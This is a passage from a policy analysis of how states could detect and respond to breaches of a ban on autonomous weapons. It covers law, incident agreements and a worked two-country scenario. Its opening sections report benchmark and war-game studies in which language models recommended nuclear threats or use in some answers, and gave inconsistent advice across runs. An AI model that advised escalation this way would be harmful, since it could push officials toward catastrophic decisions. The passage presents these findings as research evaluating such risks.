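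The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI. It collected about 380,000 answers by asking eight models for advice in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and repeating every question five times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

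In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

The models' advice often changed from one run to the next. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked a model about retaliation might therefore get different advice by asking again. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because real countries have different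 nuclear strategies.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a change of model cannot explain why it seemed much more dangerous in Payne's. Part of the difference arises because Payne's study counts games rather than individual answers. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would have about a 28 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a 16-turn game, roughly the average length of Payne's. That is still well below 64 per cent, and the deadlines, the hostile opponent and the way Payne counted threats may account for the rest.

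In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that AI escalation depends mostly on the goals the game sets. They had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, and avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war came only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

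They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which feature of their game made it calmer than Payne's. Their players could write any move, while his picked from a list. They suggest a good test, which is to run one model through one scenario a few hundred times, with and without an assigned goal, and with and without a list of moves.

It is unclear whether newer models are more restrained. GPT-4 was less confrontational than GPT-3.5 in the Taiwan game, but Xu and colleagues often found more dangerous behaviour in models that reasoned better. The 2026 studies used different games from the earlier ones, and companies have since released newer models. More runs of a single game will not settle the question because, as League and Dawson point out, repeating a biased measurement gives a precise but wrong answer.

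### Games about broken rules

None of these experiments tested how people would respond if a rival broke a ban on AI weapons, and no published game or survey appears to have done so.

The closest human game concerned safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, two American research organisations, ran it with expert players. According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should follow such rules even if China agreed to them and then broke them, because the rules would still reduce the risk of accidents. This suggests that a rule can keep its support after one side breaks it. But safety rules protect the side that follows them, whereas an army that gives up autonomous attacks may lose an advantage.

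Existing agreements may not cover uncrewed systems. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an expensive American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) notes that these manoeuvres would have violated a US–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had had a crew. Because it had none, the United States could not point to a breach.

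Jensen and colleagues came closest to testing how language models respond to a breach. In one of their scenarios, an unstable government has bought material for a nuclear weapon on the illicit market and is willing to violate the binding Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model must recommend a military operation, covert sabotage or no action. Across the 25 scenarios of this kind, the models chose the middle level of intervention in most of their answers. DeepSeek chose the highest level more often than any other model, but in only 9 per cent of its answers.

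These results should be read with some caution. The paper's printed example swaps the labels, putting "no intervention" beside the military operation and "high intervention" beside doing nothing. If the same mistake affected the scoring, the results for that scenario would be reversed. The answer options also left out diplomacy and sanctions. DeepSeek once tried to recommend them by answering "D", which was not an option, and the researchers recorded a failure.

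### An experiment on a broken ban

A survey experiment could test the main disagreements about retaliation directly. Every participant would read about the same attack, in which a neighbour's drone kills three soldiers. A binding treaty requires a person to choose every target, and everyone accepts that the neighbour launched the drone. The uncertainty is about whether the drone chose the target itself. Researchers would then randomly vary three things:

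| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| When the evidence arrives | One day after the attack | Three months after |
| Chance that the drone chose its own target | 60% | 95% |
| Responses available | Nothing, a protest, sanctions, autonomous attacks in return, or an airstrike | The same, plus demanding the attack record and sending the wreck to a neutral laboratory |

Evidence that arrives quickly is usually weaker, so real cases can rarely show whether a government reacted to how soon the evidence came or how certain it was. The experiment could separate the two effects by giving some participants strong evidence after a day and others weak evidence after three months.

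Two more groups should read about the same attack, one with no treaty in force and the other with only a voluntary promise. Without these groups, researchers could not tell whether people were punishing the treaty breach or avenging the soldiers. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that the deaths might matter much more than the breach.

The survey should measure retaliation and support for the rule separately, because an autonomous attack in return might be less violent than an airstrike but do more damage to the ban. Participants could say whether their own army should keep to the treaty, whether their country should stay in it, and whether they would accept inspections. Some would later learn that a pilot had chosen the target after all. Their answers would show whether those who had backed retaliation were willing to reverse it, which matters because even a fairly accurate test can produce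 many false alarms.

A survey could feasibly recruit enough participants. Suppose 30 per cent of participants support an airstrike when the evidence is weak and 45 per cent when it is strong. Researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The same 320 people could be used for all three comparisons in the table, because each person would read one version of each row. Testing whether speed matters more when the evidence is weak would take about four times as many people, if that effect were equally large. The groups without a binding treaty would need extra participants.

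A war game of the same size would be impractical because each team counts as one result, so 320 results from teams of four would require 1,280 players. A few team games alongside the survey could show how people reach their decisions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national security experience, so recruiting suitable people is possible. In some games, a second team could play the accused government, knowing whether the drone had malfunctioned. It could confess, deny everything or hand over its records, and the accusers would decide whether to believe it.

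The participants would still risk nothing. Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and short timelines may make players bolder than they would be in a real crisis. The absolute numbers are therefore unreliable: if 45 per cent of players choose an airstrike, it does not follow that 45 per cent of governments would. Comparisons between versions of a game are more reliable, provided the boldness affects each version about equally.

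Researchers could also put the questions to language models thousands of times to help find confusing wording before recruiting anyone. But the models could not replace the officers if they still made the same decisions when simulating pacifists as when simulating sociopaths.

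## What responses could enforce a ban with less risk of war?

Several responses to a suspected breach are stronger than a protest but milder than bombing. Suppose again that a binding treaty requires a person to choose every target. If a government starts with mild steps and adds stronger ones as the evidence improves, it can act within an hour without risking a wider war over one radio recording.

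No treaty sets the standards of evidence in the table. They follow Tucker's suggestion of matching the proof to the purpose.

| Response | Evidence it should require | Earliest start | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | One specific sign, such as a drone that sent no radio signal | Within an hour | Nothing to undo |
| Request for data | A known attack and a reason to doubt that a person chose the target | Within a day | Delete the data, though nobody can unlearn it |
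| Challenge inspection | Two kinds of evidence, or a request that went unanswered | Within days | Inspectors leave, but remember what they saw |
| Public attribution | Findings that a neutral laboratory has repeated | Within weeks | Publish a correction, which fewer people will notice |
| Limits on components | Proof that the part was in the weapon | Within weeks | Issue export licences again |
| Sanctions | Strong evidence of both the breach and the culprit | Weeks to months | Lift them, though lost trade may not return |
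| Suspension of treaty benefits, such as voting rights | Near certainty, from a body the accuser does not control | Months | Restore the benefits |
| Force | An armed attack and a known attacker | At once, in self-defence | Impossible |

Stronger responses do not always require more evidence of autonomy. An export regulator only needs to know that a company's module was in the weapon, so officials can restrict components before investigators learn whether the drone was operating autonomously. Legally, the use of force does not require proof of autonomy.

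### What the law allows

A government can always respond with retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks none of its own obligations, without first proving a breach. It can recall an ambassador, cut off aid or, if no trade agreement prevents it, stop buying the other country's oil. As long as no treaty restricts autonomous weapons, a government that objects to an attack only because the weapon was autonomous cannot lawfully go further.

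Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal, such as freezing another state's assets in breach of an agreement. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Act* (Centre for International Law copy, 2001), which courts often treat as customary law. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, give notice of its plans and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and they must not involve the threat or use of force. Their only lawful purpose is to make the violator stop and repair the damage, so they must end once it has done so.

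A government that takes countermeasures bears the legal risk of being wrong about the facts. For example, if it freezes another state's assets over an attack it blames on a banned autonomous weapon, and a pilot turns out to have controlled the attack, the government has itself broken the law.

The law is less clear about who may take countermeasures. An injured state may, and a state counts as injured if the breach particularly affects it or radically changes the position of every other party. One state's autonomous attacks might change every party's position in this way if each had given up these weapons only because the others had. Otherwise, parties other than the victim could demand that the violator stop, but the articles don't settle whether they could take countermeasures on the victim's behalf.

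Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party commits a "material breach" by violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose, the others may be able to suspend or end the treaty. In the Lieber Institute's *International Humanitarian Law and the Law of Treaties* (2025), Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, explains that humanitarian treaties are an exception. For example, a state may not abuse its prisoners because its enemy has done so.

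Whether the exception covered a ban on autonomous weapons might depend on what the ban protected. A rule against drones that target people looks humanitarian, but one against drones that target radars looks more like arms control, so a victim might be able to suspend it. Withdrawing would also be slow, because a state that leaves the Geneva Conventions during a war remains bound until the war ends, and the CCW has a similar rule.

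A state may use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence against an armed attack. This depends on whether an attack happened and who launched it, so a finding that a drone was autonomous does not add to a government's right to use force. A drone that kills thirty soldiers may justify a military response whether or not a person chose the target. Secretly installing banned software is not an armed attack. Two armies already at war can bomb each other's drone bases as ordinary military targets, whether or not the drones are autonomous.

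Reprisals are the most disputed response. In war, a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes a tribunal that would allow a reprisal only if it is a last resort, follows a warning, is proportionate to the enemy's violation, and is decided at the highest political or military level. The guide adds that customary law gives no right to reprisals in civil wars. The ICRC sees a trend towards outlawing reprisals and lists targets that are always off limits, including civilians, prisoners and the wounded.

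Some governments dispute parts of that list. The United States argues that the bans on reprisals in Additional Protocol I remove a deterrent that protects civilians. When Britain joined the protocol, it reserved the right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the protocol would otherwise prohibit.

An army that answered autonomous attacks on its tanks with autonomous attacks on enemy tanks would hit nothing on the ICRC's list, and it might call this a lawful reprisal unless the treaty ruled it out. One argument for allowing the threat comes from CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which holds that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. But the threat works only if each side can tell whether the other is complying, and neither can easily see which mode a drone is in. Drafters could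 rule out such reprisals by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the banned weapons.

### Acting before anyone settles the blame

The victim can take some of the most useful early steps without accusing anyone. In the first hour, it can ask the other army to keep every recording from the area, including those its computers would normally overwrite. It can also photograph the wreck, log who handles it and invite neutral specialists to watch the memory being copied. The wreck is usually on the victim's side of the front, so the other army cannot keep the specialists out. If neutral specialists had copied the drones' memory in Zaporizhzhia in the first week, other governments would have depended less on Ukraine's account.

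To prevent another attack, both armies could stop flying that type of drone within, say, 20 kilometres of the site for 72 hours. Neither would have to admit fault, just as airlines sometimes ground an aircraft type after an unexplained crash without admitting that the design is to blame. A pause is easier to check than a promise of human control, because defenders can see whether drones arrive but not whether a person chose their targets. An army that depended on the drones might refuse to stop even if it had kept the treaty, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of guilt.

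Agreeing on such steps during a battle would be difficult. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) recommends that governments settle beforehand whom to contact, when to suspend a system, and how to distinguish an accident or malfunction from a deliberate act.

### A body that can name the violator

The chemical weapons investigators are a promising model because they can name an attacker and no single state can veto their work. A similar team for autonomous weapons would need software engineers and drone technicians instead of chemists. The treaty organisation proposed by Gubrud and Altmann would check attack records, arrange consultations between governments, build technical expertise and hold inquiries when it had a mandate. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted a non-governmental monitor to work alongside it, as one does for the bans on landmines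 and cluster munitions.

The new team would have to work faster than the team it is modeled on, which took almost five years to identify the attacker at Douma. Permanent staff and a right to open cases without a new vote would remove much of the political delay, but they would not help investigators enter a base that an army wanted to keep closed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses that problem by letting any member demand a challenge inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused needs broad support to block it. But members have apparently never used the procedure, perhaps because an accuser would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

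Laboratories would also need shared standards before the first case, such as how to copy a drone's memory and how to report any remaining doubt. Organisers could send the laboratories wrecks from test flights, without revealing which drones a pilot had controlled, to measure how often their tests fail.

Daley suggests something similar for monitoring AI training. A panel trusted by both sides would protect its methods but publish its conclusions with their margins of uncertainty. He points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that the nuclear test-ban treaty later used. Its work shows that technical cooperation can begin before a political agreement, though Daley thinks AI is changing too quickly to spend twenty years on such testing.

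### Hotlines and an agreement on incidents

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their navies and provided for regular consultations. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS (2021), proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Governments would agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near foreign forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and discuss incidents, perhaps over a hotline. They might also declare that their autonomous systems will not fire unless fired upon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* revives the proposal and suggests building on US–China talks about incidents at sea.

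Other countries can check compliance with such an agreement by watching what a drone does, without reading its code. A drone that crosses an agreed line has broken the rule whether a person or software was steering. For the same reason, though, the agreement could not enforce a rule about who chooses the targets. Tom Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), lists a drone's position, markings and broadcasts among the things outsiders can verify, but not whether it is operating autonomously.

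Similar agreements have had mixed results. The 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions, but Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. Indian and Chinese troops have fought along their border despite several agreements, although they mostly used fists and clubs instead of guns. Shugart warns that in a crisis, one side might treat a broken agreement as a justification for escalating. He also thinks China sees military contacts as a reward for better behaviour, so a hotline might go unanswered when both countries most needed it.

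Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, a state can ask another to explain unusual military activity and expect a reply within 48 hours. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes using the agreement as a basis for similar measures on AI. A private query can clear up a misunderstanding, but it cannot stop a government that has decided to attack. In February 2022, Ukraine used the procedure to ask about Russian troops near its border. Russia did not answer in time and invaded within two weeks.

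### One incident, from the first hour to the first month

Suppose two treaty members, Arden and Brenna, are fighting a limited war over a border district. At 06:10 a Brennan drone dives into an Ardenian army truck and kills two soldiers. Brenna admits the drone was its own, so the only question is whether a person chose the truck. The first two percentages come from the earlier false-alarm calculation, in which 1 attack in 100 broke the rule.

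| Time | New evidence | Chance of a breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Receivers recorded no control signal | 16% | Arden calls the hotline, asks Brenna to keep its records and proposes a local pause |
| First day | The wreck has no antenna, but a fibre link is still possible | 43% | Arden requests the attack record and invites neutral investigators |
| First week | Laboratories read the memory of an unexploded drone from the same group | 94% | Arden formally demands compliance and an inspection; exporters hold back the module |
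| First month | Brenna has produced no record | 99% | The treaty body names Brenna, and members impose sanctions |

The first-week figure assumes that the memory test has the same error rates as the earlier tests and that its errors are independent of theirs. This figure may be too high, because the drone in the laboratory is not the one that hit the truck. The last figure assumes that a record is five times as likely to be missing after a violation as after a permitted attack.

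In the first hour, an Ardenian general asks to let the army's own drones choose their targets. The defence minister should refuse, because Brenna has probably kept the treaty, which would make Arden the first to break it. Arden can still jam the incoming drones, shoot them down and bomb the site they came from.

Arden sends its formal demand in the first week, along with notice of possible countermeasures and an offer to talk. This meets the legal conditions early, so Arden can act as soon as the investigators report.

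Suppose that on the twentieth day, Brenna hands over a sealed recording that shows a pilot steering through a fibre-optic cable and selecting the truck. The code matches. Arden withdraws its demand and the exporters release the modules. The mistake has only delayed a shipment and caused some ill feeling.

The timetable suits an incident involving one truck better than a major offensive. If Brenna sent 200 silent drones in one night, Arden could not wait a month to respond. But Arden would also have many more wrecks to examine, so investigators might reach the same certainty within days.

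### Four hard cases

If the violator was a permanent member of the Security Council and vetoed UN sanctions, the treaty's members could still vote to publish a finding, suspend the violator's voting rights and coordinate their own sanctions. Freezing its assets would be legally riskier for any member that did not legally count as injured by the breach. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, so using force to punish a breach would be reckless.

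Members could not take countermeasures against a state outside the treaty over autonomy alone, because that state would not be breaking any obligation under the treaty. They could still publish evidence, withhold components and use retorsion. A member at war with such a state might also have to obey a limit that its enemy ignored. Under the CCW, however, a member owes a protocol's duties to an outside state only if that state accepts and applies the protocol. This protects members from being bound by limits their enemy rejects, but it also means that a CCW protocol would not restrict autonomous attacks between Russia and Ukraine if either country stayed out.

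Governments are often reluctant to accuse an ally, even though supplying its weapons may give them the most influence over it. The ICRC considers that a violation of humanitarian law concerns other states as well as the injured one. Under the Centre for International Law's text of the 2001 articles, a state that knowingly helps another to commit a breach shares responsibility if the rule binds them both. A government that kept sending an ally drone parts after investigators had reported a breach could therefore be in breach too. Governments would not have to accuse an ally if the treaty body opened an inquiry after every incident that met fixed criteria.

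Components from the open market are hard to withhold. If export controls tripled the price of a $300 computer module, an army that used 30,000 a month would pay an extra $18 million a month, which a large country at war could easily afford. A shortage might hurt more than the higher price, but the army could switch to another chip. Manufacturers might be able to disable a product remotely. But Argüello advises governments to find out before they buy who can modify or suspend a system, so careful armies would avoid such products.

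Controls may do more to produce evidence than to stop the weapons. If sellers recorded the serial number and buyer of each module, investigators who found a module in a wreck could trace the reseller and ask its government to act.

### Automatic penalties or discretion?

Members could write penalties into the treaty that would follow automatically from a finding of a violation. Roberts found that governments usually lacked the will to punish violators, and automatic penalties would not require them to find it each time. Allies and rivals would face the same treatment, and a violator could not hope that an election would change the response. A penalty that is sure to follow can also be milder and still deter as much. In the earlier deterrence model, a certain loss of 6 deters as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 30. For undeclared AI training, Daley suggests graduated consequences such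 as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

Automatic penalties would also apply to mistaken findings. A third country could frame a rival so that the treaty's members would punish that rival. Governments that feared false accusations might not join. A rich government might accept a fixed penalty and break the ban anyway. Ministers would also have less to bargain with. The American threat against Syria in 2013 led to a disarmament deal partly because President Obama could call off the airstrikes.

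Automatic action makes most sense for the mildest responses. A private query, an instruction to keep records and a request for data do little harm to an innocent state, and evidence may be lost during any delay. Members could agree that inspections and the loss of voting rights take effect unless a large majority votes to stop them.

The World Trade Organization has an extreme version of that rule, under which a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it. The United States still got around it by blocking the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore need to prevent any single member from blocking the replacement of its investigators.

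Governments should decide case by case whether to impose broad sanctions or use force, because a mistake could do more harm than the original breach. The treaty could still require them to meet within a fixed time after a finding and to explain publicly why they did or did not act.
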